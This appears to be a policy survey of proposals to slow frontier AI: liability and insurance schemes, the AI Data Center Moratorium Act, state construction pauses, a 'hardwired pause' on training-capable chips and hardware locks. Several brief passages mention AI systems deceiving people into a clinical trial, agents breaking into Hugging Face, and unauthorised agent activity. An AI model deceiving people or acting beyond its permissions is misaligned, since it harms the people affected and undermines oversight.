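Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers liability to a tax because he expects it to be easier to trace an actual injury to a particular AI system than to estimate how much risk a training run adds. A tax suits carbon because scientists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station.

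Liability could slow a release if waiting made the model safer. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and three more months of testing would halve that chance. Waiting would reduce expected damages by $1 billion (0.1% of $1 trillion). A company that had to pay in full would wait unless releasing the model three months earlier was worth more than $1 billion. But a company with only $50 billion could not lose more than that, so waiting would reduce its expected loss by just $50 million, and it would probably release the model.

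### Weil's punitive damages and compulsory insurance

This limit on what a company can lose is the main weakness of ordinary liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes charging companies for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

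In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

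Those punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. American courts have been reluctant to allow such high multiples, and they usually require proof of malice or recklessness. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules themselves, but he prefers legislation because companies need to know the rules before they take the risk.

He would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. This would bring in an insurer that may be more cautious than the developer, and would make the developer pay for risk from the moment it deploys the model. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, also recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and wider punitive damages.

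### Aguirre's tiers

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes reserving strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, because Aguirre thinks this combination creates the most acute risks. Ordinary fault-based liability would still apply to the maker of a self-driving car, which acts on its own but does only one job, and to the developer of a highly intelligent general system that could do little without a human directing it.

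A developer could also get this lighter treatment, known as a safe harbour, by keeping its compute at least ten times below Aguirre's caps, or by convincing an agency or accredited auditor that its system was safe and controllable. Where strict liability did apply, victims could recover the full amount from any one of the responsible companies, and the companies would then have to divide the cost among themselves. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* add personal liability for executives and board members in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases. The threat of prison could make executives cautious even when their company could never pay for the damage.

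Aguirre hopes companies would respond by not building top-tier systems until they could control them. If they went ahead anyway, a judge could order them to stop. Agents like those that broke into Hugging Face would probably belong in this tier, so the rule could now affect much frontier work.

Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy, while Aguirre sees it as a quick first step. New regulation is slow. The EU's AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. But Aguirre does not think liability is the right way to prevent large-scale risks, and he wants licensing to follow.

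### Would liability slow anyone?

Weil's punitive damages depend on small accidents happening much more often than catastrophes. Each accident has to carry a share of the catastrophe's cost, so

largest catastrophe covered = accidents per catastrophe × most a company can pay.

If a company can pay $50 billion and, for every catastrophe, there are 1,000 smaller accidents that reveal the risk, punitive damages for those accidents can account for a catastrophe of up to $50 trillion. With only ten such accidents per catastrophe, the limit falls to $500 billion. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that smaller accidents happen, but nobody knows how many there are for each catastrophe. Weil accepts that approval before release may be necessary if such accidents are rare.

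Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger. He would set higher punitive damages for accidents more closely linked to catastrophic risk, so that companies would gain most from preventing those. Juries would have to estimate that link as well as the chance of a catastrophe, but Weil argues that regulators have to make similar estimates with less evidence, because they act before anything has gone wrong.

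Causation is harder to deal with. If a terrorist uses several chatbots and a library of textbooks to make a weapon, victims may be unable to show which source made the difference. Some effects are too indirect for any lawsuit. In Weil's example, a company publishes a model's weights and helps its rivals catch up, which leads another laboratory to rush out a dangerous product. Victims could not plausibly sue the first company, so he thinks open-weight models may need direct regulation.

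Insurers may refuse cover because they have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Weil's proposal would then forbid deployment unless investors gave the developer enough money to insure itself. Insurers would in effect impose a release freeze, possibly because they lacked data rather than because the model was dangerous.

If insurers did offer cover, they would limit it. With a $10 billion limit, the insurer of the model in the earlier example would expect to pay 0.2% × $10 billion = $20 million, or 1% of the expected harm. The premium alone would therefore give the developer little reason to slow down.

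### Liability bills in 2025 and 2026

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), introduced in the Senate in 2025, would let people sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and dangerously defective products, according to PolicyRisk. A developer would be liable for a defective product even if it had taken "all possible care", as Leake & Andersson explain in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. This liability is narrower than under Weil's rule because the victim would have to show that the product was defective or unreasonably dangerous. A more recent Senate draft combines similar claims with limits on state AI laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

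The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) comes closer to Weil's rule. This model bill for state legislatures would make developers of models above 10^26 FLOP strictly liable for catastrophes. These include major disruption of critical infrastructure and events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500 or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is kept inside a company's laboratories.

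But the model bill adds no liability for the smaller accidents on which Weil's punitive damages depend, and it does not require insurance. So a developer would pay only after a catastrophe, when it might not have enough money to cover the damages.

Illinois's SB 3444 would instead protect developers from liability for critical harms if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

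### Moving abroad and shifting the risk

Companies could escape a tax based on where chips are located by training models abroad and selling them at home. A tax on sales to domestic customers would be harder to avoid. Wyden's staff have not settled how to treat foreign data centres, but they would tax payments to data centres in space. Companies that run AI in their own data centres have no receipts to tax, so under the staff's plan the government would calculate minimum receipts for the largest operators from their costs plus a profit margin.

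A developer that moved abroad could still face lawsuits in the countries where its model did harm, but victims might be unable to collect damages if it kept its assets elsewhere. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Requiring developers to carry insurance before they can sell in a country would also help, because the insurer could pay victims without a foreign court's help.

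A company could limit its liability by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money. If the subsidiary had $100 million and its model did $10 billion of damage, victims could recover only 1% of their losses, and the parent would keep its other assets. The Future of Life Institute's bill would extend liability to companies under common control and void contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability. But it counts a company as having control only if it has day-to-day managerial authority over AI development, so a parent that supplied the money and took the profits but left the managers alone might escape liability. An insurance requirement would narrow this gap, because even a subsidiary with no money would need insurance before it could deploy a model.

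## The AI Data Center Moratorium Act: stopping new construction

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would forbid anyone in the United States to build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress passes a set of AI laws. A compute tax, by contrast, would let companies that can afford it keep adding chips. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the plan on 25 March 2026, when Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 4214. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with the same provisions, H.R. 9442, on 24 June.

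### What counts as an AI data centre

The bill would cover any site, whatever its size, that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It would also cover any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling for its hardware or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack, even if nobody runs AI there. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one rack use about 20 kilowatts. The cooling and rack-power conditions would exclude many large conventional data centres but include some scientific supercomputers.

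An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 20 megawatts can run about 14,000 of them. They could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than seven months. If the bill relied on the power threshold alone, a company could do substantial training at a site below it.

From the day of enactment, construction and upgrades could not "commence or proceed". Builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites, even those with permits. The bill does not define "upgrading", but its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks. Replacing old chips with faster ones would therefore probably count as an upgrade, but replacing a broken chip with an identical one probably would not.

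The sponsors have described this part more narrowly. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) refers to the expansion of existing sites, which may not include putting new chips in an old building. The difference could be large. If the work chips do per watt doubled every two years, an owner who replaced them all after four years would have four times the compute in the same building.

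### When construction could resume

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress expressly ended it and had passed laws that met these conditions:

- Federal officials review and approve AI products before release.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth that AI companies generate.
- New or upgraded data centres do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

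Some of these standards would be almost impossible to meet, since almost any large building does some harm to the environment. But Congress could repeal the moratorium whenever it had the votes.

The lasting safeguard would be a licence for release, which is stricter than anything in the three licensing bills. None of the conditions limits training, so companies could still train models and use them internally without approval.

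### Inspections and exports

The Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre's energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and finances. It would not have to report how many chips a site had or what they were used for. The department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The permit condition would matter to any company that hoped to build again. But the bill sets no fines, whereas S. 2938 would impose fines of at least $1 million a day.

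The Commerce Department would have to ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires Congress to pass. The European Union would probably not qualify, because its AI Act doesn't require approval before release. The ban would affect allies as well as China, and it could outlast the moratorium. Chipmakers would lose many customers at home and abroad, so they would probably produce fewer AI chips even without a limit on manufacturing.

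### Prospects in Congress

The Senate sent S. 4214 to its Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) listed no further action by the end of August. In March, most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea of a moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). The House bill began with nine cosponsors. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also called for a national moratorium in June.

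Support grew after the November elections. Senator Hawley, the sponsor of S. 2938, urged Republicans to back a moratorium before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill (Times Republican, 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*). Like the licensing bills, both versions will lapse in January unless they pass first.

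Representative Greg Landsman, a Democrat on Pallone's committee, plans a milder bill that would let construction continue. It would make data centres pay for the power and grid equipment they need, disclose their water use and stop signing secrecy agreements with officials, according to *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026).

### What would slow down

Existing data centers would keep training and serving models. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas, by September 2026. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that Epoch AI puts their capacity at 618 megawatts. That is enough to power about 440,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in just over two months. *A Narrow Path* would ban any larger run.

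If the upgrade clause also stopped owners from installing better chips, a company could give more compute to research only by taking it from customers, and vice versa. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, uses 66 for capabilities R&D, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and would have tripled its total in a year.

| | Capabilities R&D | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 66 | 34 |
| After a year without a moratorium | 198 | 102 |
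| Moratorium, same shares | 66 | 34 |
| Moratorium, customers' compute doubles | 32 | 68 |
| Moratorium, half of customers' compute moves to research | 83 | 17 |

Under the moratorium, research gets less than half the compute it would otherwise have had, even when the company favours research over customers. Better methods would still make each unit of compute more productive.

Under a moratorium, the largest training run could keep growing for a while. A run of 10^26 FLOP over a hundred days takes less than 2% of the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2025. With a fifth of that capacity, the company could do a run more than ten times as large without any new construction. A moratorium would therefore limit total research before it limited any single model.

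The overhang from a construction moratorium would also be less likely to cause a sudden jump in compute than one from a training cap. Once a training cap ends, developers can immediately use chips they already own, but after a moratorium they would first have to finish buildings, secure power and install chips. They could apply better methods straight away in either case.

### Ordinary AI use and the sponsors' other aims

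felipecalerof objects that a data centre moratorium would affect the use of AI as much as training and R&D. It would slow the spread of less capable AI, which brings economic benefits and helps institutions prepare for stronger systems. It would also affect specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and carries little catastrophic risk.

The effect might be even less well targeted than he suggests. If compute became scarce, frontier developers could outbid hospitals and start-ups for it. The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute would also face less competition, because newcomers could not build their own data centres. The bill has no rule about how companies divide their compute, but Congress could protect ordinary users by adding the AI Futures Project's minimum share for customers.

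Slowing the use of AI is one of the sponsors' aims. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the bill as a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity, and the bill's findings quote the 2023 open letter. The sponsors also want to protect jobs and limit harm to privacy and mental health, as Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Their other concerns include water supplies, pollution and electricity prices. Noor cites a Bloomberg analysis that found power costs had risen by 267% in five years in some areas with many data centres.

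The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Los Angeles Times that a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and raise costs for families. Democratic Senator John Fetterman opposes the bill because he thinks it would give China the lead in AI. The export ban partly addresses his concern, since it would also deny China American hardware, but China could keep building with its own chips.

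Concern about electricity and water could bring in far more votes than concern about superintelligence, but it could also make the coalition unstable. A data centre that supplied its own power, saved water and hired union workers would satisfy many local critics while still training the same models. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that people who want companies to pay their costs are not necessarily prepared to stop construction nationally. Landsman's bill might satisfy those people.

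### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to join the Texas grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). He told regulators and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, to stop approving data centre connections until the audit was done. Requests for new connections had reached an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the most power the grid has ever supplied at once, though the state's chief utility regulator expects much of the demand never to appear.

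The order did not stop construction, and a site with its own power plant did not need a grid connection. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centre projects. Gas-fired power plants need air permits, so many developers could no longer avoid the pause by generating their own electricity.

The agency had trouble enforcing this. Its automated system kept approving some construction permits until campaign groups noticed, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. In October the agency suspended 17 permits and switched to paper applications.

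Texas resumed normal reviews on 16 November, after ERCOT had finished collecting information about the effects on communities but before it had reported its audit findings, which are due on 10 December. The connection pause was supposed to last until the audit was complete. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre project. Governor Greg Abbott has since lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has promised to keep projects paused until legislators pass stricter rules. Developers are rushing to get permits before she takes office, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*.

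Abbott halted approvals in one of the main states for AI construction without needing a new law. But he was worried about the grid and local communities, so the pause did not target frontier AI. The federal bill would have stopped work on the last two buildings at Abilene, which Epoch AI estimates came online around 1 November. If they are as large as the other six, they added about 200 megawatts during the pause.

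### State and local limits

New York has banned data centre projects above 50 megawatts for a year, according to Tom's Hardware. A site just below that limit could run about 36,000 H100s and complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than three months. The threshold makes sense for protecting the grid, but it is too high to prevent large training runs.

In New Mexico, Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large data centre projects on her first day in office. Legislators are considering a moratorium that might last 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed a moratorium in July, worries that new supporters will weaken the rules that follow it. Some of those supporters had backed Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in the state for Oracle and OpenAI.

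Towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina have also passed temporary bans. In November, voters in 13 states decided at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres and nearly always favoured tighter limits, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

| Measure | What stops | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
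| Federal bill | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Training and use at existing sites | When Congress passes the required laws and ends it |
| Texas grid order, August 2026 | New grid connections for data centres | Construction; sites with their own power | When the audit is complete |
| Texas permit order, September 2026 | New environmental permits for data centre projects | Work that already had permits | Ended on 16 November 2026 |
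| New York ban | Projects above 50 megawatts | Smaller projects | After a year |
| New Mexico proposal | New large data centres | Existing data centres | Perhaps after 18 months |

States and towns can already delay construction, but their authority to do so comes from laws about land, electricity and pollution. An official who refused an air permit because of what a future AI model might do would probably have a weaker legal case than one who refused it because of emissions from gas turbines.

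### Ways around a construction ban

A company can't easily hide a 100-megawatt building. Generating its own power would not exempt it from the federal bill either, because the 20-megawatt threshold applies regardless of where the electricity comes from.

A company might try to spread its chips across several sites of 19 megawatts each. The bill treats adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites as one if the same company controls them, but it does not specify whether a fibre-optic cable between distant sites counts as a connection. Inspectors could still stop construction if they showed that the company planned to use a site for AI at scale.

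Conventional data centres leave a larger gap. A company could legally build a 100-megawatt site with air cooling and low-power racks for ordinary web services, then start running AI there once it was finished. Regulators could treat installing AI chips as a banned upgrade, but they would need to inspect sites that had not previously counted as AI data centres.

The most serious problem is that construction could move. Developers can avoid a state ban by building in another state and a federal ban by building abroad. The export ban is meant to prevent them from building abroad, but American officials already struggle to control where chips go. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, for suspected smuggling, and that the department did not put it on an export blacklist until 23 November 2026.

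Even a perfectly enforced export ban would leave foreign data centres with the chips they already had. The bill covers transfers of hardware but not the rental of computing power, so an American company could rent those chips to train a model.

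## The "hardwired pause": ending production of chips that can train models

A ban on new data centres does not stop factories from making AI chips, which companies can install abroad. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that most plans for a halt limit access to large numbers of chips or monitor how people use them. In October 2026, 26 researchers from the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper that instead proposed a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and switch to chips that can only run existing ones.

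David Krueger of the University of Montreal argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that a construction moratorium is not enough and that governments need to target the chips. No one could use an inference-only chip to advance the frontier, even after stealing it or smuggling it abroad.

### From the old chips to the new ones

Factories would first stop making "training-capable" chips, such as those Nvidia sells for large data centres. They would then switch to inference-only chips. As these became plentiful, governments would phase out the old chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

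Designing and making the new chips would take time, and until they arrived, the old ones would have to run existing models under inspection, much as under Plan A. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician Will Fithian, another of the researchers, says the tools for checking this are still in development.

The philosopher Wesley Holliday, who also worked on the paper, told Nautilus that the paper studies a case in which the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can confirm that the other is too. He thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining, but the full ten-year pause would require both countries.

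### Chips with a model built in

An ordinary AI chip can run almost any model. It loads the model's weights from memory, multiplies them by the incoming data, and can then load a different model. A designer can instead build a single model into the chip. The circuit layout then fixes the model's architecture, the sequence of calculations that turns a question into an answer. The weights become part of the circuits too, so nobody can change them.

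Training a model means repeatedly changing its weights, which a chip with built-in weights cannot do. The chip can run the forward pass, but it has no circuits for the backward pass and no way to store updated weights. A million of these chips could process a huge number of queries, but they could not change the model built into them.

A more flexible kind of inference-only chip would run any model that an authority had approved, and would restrict the operations that training needs. Operators could replace a faulty model without replacing the hardware, but this kind of chip is easier to misuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that people could probably repurpose some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, and cites a blog post about doing this with Amazon's Inferentia. Designers would have to make future chips especially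 bad at training, for example by fixing the order of their operations.

Chipmakers already have commercial reasons to specialise. Training processes large batches of data in parallel, whereas a model generates its answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the chip can read the weights, as AI Central's *Cerebras* explains. But the model must also process the user's prompt, which it does in parallel and which takes a lot of calculation. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes several partnerships in 2025 and 2026 that split these two jobs between different hardware. Specialised chips generated the answers, and in most cases general-purpose graphics processors, which can also train models, processed the prompts. A data centre full of today's inference equipment could therefore still contain many training-capable chips, and a hardwired pause would need replacements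 for both jobs.

### Why a pause would make these chips more profitable

Chips for a single model already exist. The start-up Taalas, which turns a specific model into hardware, raised $169 million in early 2026, according to Turing Post. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a commentary on the working paper, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen point out that customers soon move on to a newer model. They expect a pause to remove much of this problem.

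Suppose a company spends $300 million preparing a chip for one model, and the chip then saves $50 million a month in running costs. The company recovers its money after six months of use. If customers switch to a new model after three months, the company loses half its investment. If a ten-year pause keeps the chip in use for eight years, the chip saves $4.8 billion.

A long life is less desirable if the built-in model has a fault. If someone found a way to make the model help with cyberattacks, for example, the operator could filter requests and answers outside the chip but could not retrain the model, so the only full repair would be new hardware. The companies whose models governments approved would also face no competition from new frontier models. In their commentary, published in English by Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues warn that these companies could become "privileged monopolists"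 unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position.

Better software tools or more computing time per question could also make the models more capable during the pause without any training. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if catastrophically dangerous models existed, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training, even on small clusters. Chips that run only approved models would do some of this work automatically. But if an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, it would be built into hardware around the world.

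### Who controls the supply chain

The plan depends on only a few firms being able to make advanced chips. Factories print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Eichengreen and colleagues report that the machines ship in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

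| Stage | Main suppliers | Governments with direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Mirrors for the machines | Zeiss | Germany |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Siltronic | Japan, Germany |
| Making the logic dies | TSMC; also Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
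| Refined rare earths | Mostly Chinese refiners | China |
| High-purity quartz | A handful of sites, notably in North Carolina | United States |

Controlling one stage of the supply chain does not always stop chip production quickly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, factories could keep making chips with the machines they already have. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* notes that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, intended mainly in case Taiwan is invaded, but using them would also stop the production of phone chips. To stop production only of chips that can train models, governments would have to regulate TSMC and a few other manufacturers directly. Controls on machines and materials would then help prevent anyone from building a secret factory.

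China is the hardest case. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the whole supply chain. But China has already been working on this for years, so it might finish before a ten-year pause ended. It can also make AI chips with older machines, though less efficiently. Fithian thinks other countries could slow down a superpower that refused to pause, but that an agreement would be much easier.

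### Could it last ten years?

Eichengreen and colleagues claim that a well-run pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. Their main argument is that to go well beyond GPT-6 Astra, a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that it was using them for something else. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips.

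Krueger says the team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. Suppose the world has 20 million training-capable chips and a cheater wants to do a training run ten times as large as Astra's. Astra's run used 100,000 chips for five months, or 500,000 chip-months, so the new run would take 5 million. If 0.1% of the chips were missing, those 20,000 chips would need almost 21 years to finish it.

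Better training methods shorten this. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years until h hidden chips could do the job in a 12-month run is

t = log(5,000,000 ÷ 12h) ÷ log r.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 0.01% of chips hidden (2,000) | 0.1% hidden (20,000) | 1% hidden (200,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 13 years | 7.5 years | 1.8 years |
| Twofold | 7.7 years | 4.4 years | 1.1 years |
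| Threefold | 4.9 years | 2.8 years | 8 months |

If 0.1% of the chips were hidden, the pause would prevent such a run for ten years only if efficiency grew by no more than about 35% a year. MIRI estimates that past gains have tripled efficiency each year. A pause would slow these gains, because researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

The table is too pessimistic in treating all the hidden chips as controlled by a single group. If a hundred owners had 200 each, even at the threefold rate it would take about seven years before any one of them could do the run within a year. But the table is also too optimistic, because a cheater might not have to start from scratch. A cheater with a stolen copy of Astra's weights could skip pretraining and use reinforcement learning to improve the model, which might take far fewer chips, so the argument from scale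 is weaker for post-training.

The plan's provision for science could also speed up efficiency gains. In Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues suggest "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for openly declared work. These sites would let some useful research continue and give governments a legal place to put some of the old hardware. But if researchers there discovered and published a better training method, a cheater could use it too. The governing body could forbid such research, but like MIRI's technical body, it would then have to decide which ideas are too dangerous to pursue.

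Existing chips would not wear out fast enough to solve the problem. If a tenth of them failed each year, 59% would still work after five years and 35% after ten. Governments would have to remove them, but their owners would want to keep them as long as customers were short of computing power.

The new chips might also arrive late. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of inference-only manufacturing as medium and gives a time frame of one to four years. If the first replacements appeared after two years and factories then replaced 5 million of the 20 million old chips each year, the phase-out would end after six years. A ten-year pause would then have full protection for only its last four years. If the agreement collapsed in the second year, none of the old chips would have been replaced.

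Once well under way, the phase-out would have an advantage over a pause that only limits how chips are used. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute keeps growing during the pause in the AI Futures Project's scenario, even when everyone complies. A country that cheats later therefore needs less time to make a secret advance, and its rivals have less time to respond. A hardwired pause would instead shrink the stock of training-capable chips. With 90% of them gone, a country that broke the agreement would need ten times as long for the same training run. At the threefold yearly rate, though, better methods would cancel that delay in just over two years.

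The smaller stock would also reduce the overhang, because developers would have to wait for factories to resume making training-capable chips after the pause ended.

States might still be tempted to cheat. Eichengreen and colleagues reply in Mint that the countries are in a repeated game, in which the losses from a broken agreement may exceed the immediate gain. This reasoning works for trade disputes, where countries must deal with each other again, but it works less well if a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will win permanently, because there may be no later round in which to punish cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* accounts for this possibility and concludes that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if the lead a cheater needs for a decisive advantage is long enough to give the other side time to respond.

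### A plain production stop

The *If Anyone Builds It* page describes a simpler measure, in which factories would stop making any specialised AI chips. Inspectors would check that factories made only other products, such as phone chips. Governments would monitor the AI chips already in use, which could keep running existing models. The description is a first sketch meant to start a discussion. The measure is stricter than the draft treaty MIRI published in November 2025, which would let production continue but send new chips to declared sites.

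A plain stop to AI chip production would be easier to check than a hardwired pause, because any new AI chip would break the rule. Under a hardwired pause, inspectors would have to examine each design and make sure that nobody could adapt it for training. Governments could also begin a plain stop without waiting for new technology.

Banning production of all AI chips would be more disruptive, because failed chips could not be replaced. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, the world would lose about half of its AI computing capacity in six and a half years, just as companies and public services were coming to depend on it. Governments would then face growing pressure to lift the ban, so it might not last as long. A hardwired pause would let chipmakers keep selling chips for running existing models, which would give companies a growing supply of computing power.

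Chipmakers would lose revenue under either plan, at least until the new chips were ready. On 14 September 2026, after AI executives had called for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, expected a pause in developing new models to have little effect on the growth of AI companies, because they could keep serving customers with current models. A ban on Nvidia's main products would be much more disruptive, particularly if replacements took four years.

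### Locks on general-purpose chips

Another option is to keep making general-purpose chips but build limits into them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would use four kinds of hardware lock:

- A FLOP cap would stop the hardware from exceeding a set amount of computing.
- With offline licensing, a chip would need a fresh licence from a regulator to keep working.
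- Model locking would restrict which models a chip could run.
- A fixed set would let a chip exchange data quickly only with a small, unchanging group of other chips, too few for a large training run.

Al Ramiah and colleagues combine these locks with a global chip registry, checks on buyers, export controls and limits on production. They acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly the changes to hardware, are not ready to use.

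Locks are more flexible than built-in models. A regulator could license a chip for medical research this year and for training a safer model later, and could loosen the limits if the danger passed. But unlike a chip with built-in weights, a locked chip still has all the circuits that training requires. If a government found a way to break the lock, it could turn its whole stock into training hardware, perhaps within days.

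Better training methods weaken a FLOP cap, just as they weaken MIRI's ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to meet regularly to lower the threshold, using broad capability tests to measure how much less compute a given level of performance requires. If the cap were permanently built into the chip, nobody could lower it on chips already in use, so it would work better with licences that expire.

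| Measure | Chips that factories could make | Chips already in use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired pause | Inference-only chips | Run approved models until replaced | Replacements may take years |
| Plain production stop | No specialised AI chips | Run existing models under monitoring | AI capacity shrinks as chips fail |
| Hardware locks | General-purpose chips with built-in limits | Need other controls | Someone may break the lock |
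| Export controls | The same as before | The same as before | Chips go to other buyers |

### How export controls differ

Export controls determine who may buy chips. In December 2025 President Trump decided to approve export licences for certain advanced chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) partly defends the decision on the grounds that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The decision affected which customers Nvidia could serve but not how many chips the factories could make. Packaging and memory limited production in 2025, so buyers elsewhere would probably have taken the chips that China could not get. If demand were weak, strict controls might reduce production somewhat, but that is not how they are meant to work.

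Controls on lithography machines come closer to limiting chip production. PauseAI notes that the Dutch government requires permits to export ASML's most advanced machines. A country that cannot get these machines will struggle to make the best chips. But the permits restrict only where new factories can open, so TSMC can keep making as many training-capable chips as its existing machines allow.

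## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: prohibiting a kind of AI

To ban superintelligence, governments would have to decide how intelligent an AI system may become, a decision they could avoid with a hardwired pause. The best-known call for such a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably".

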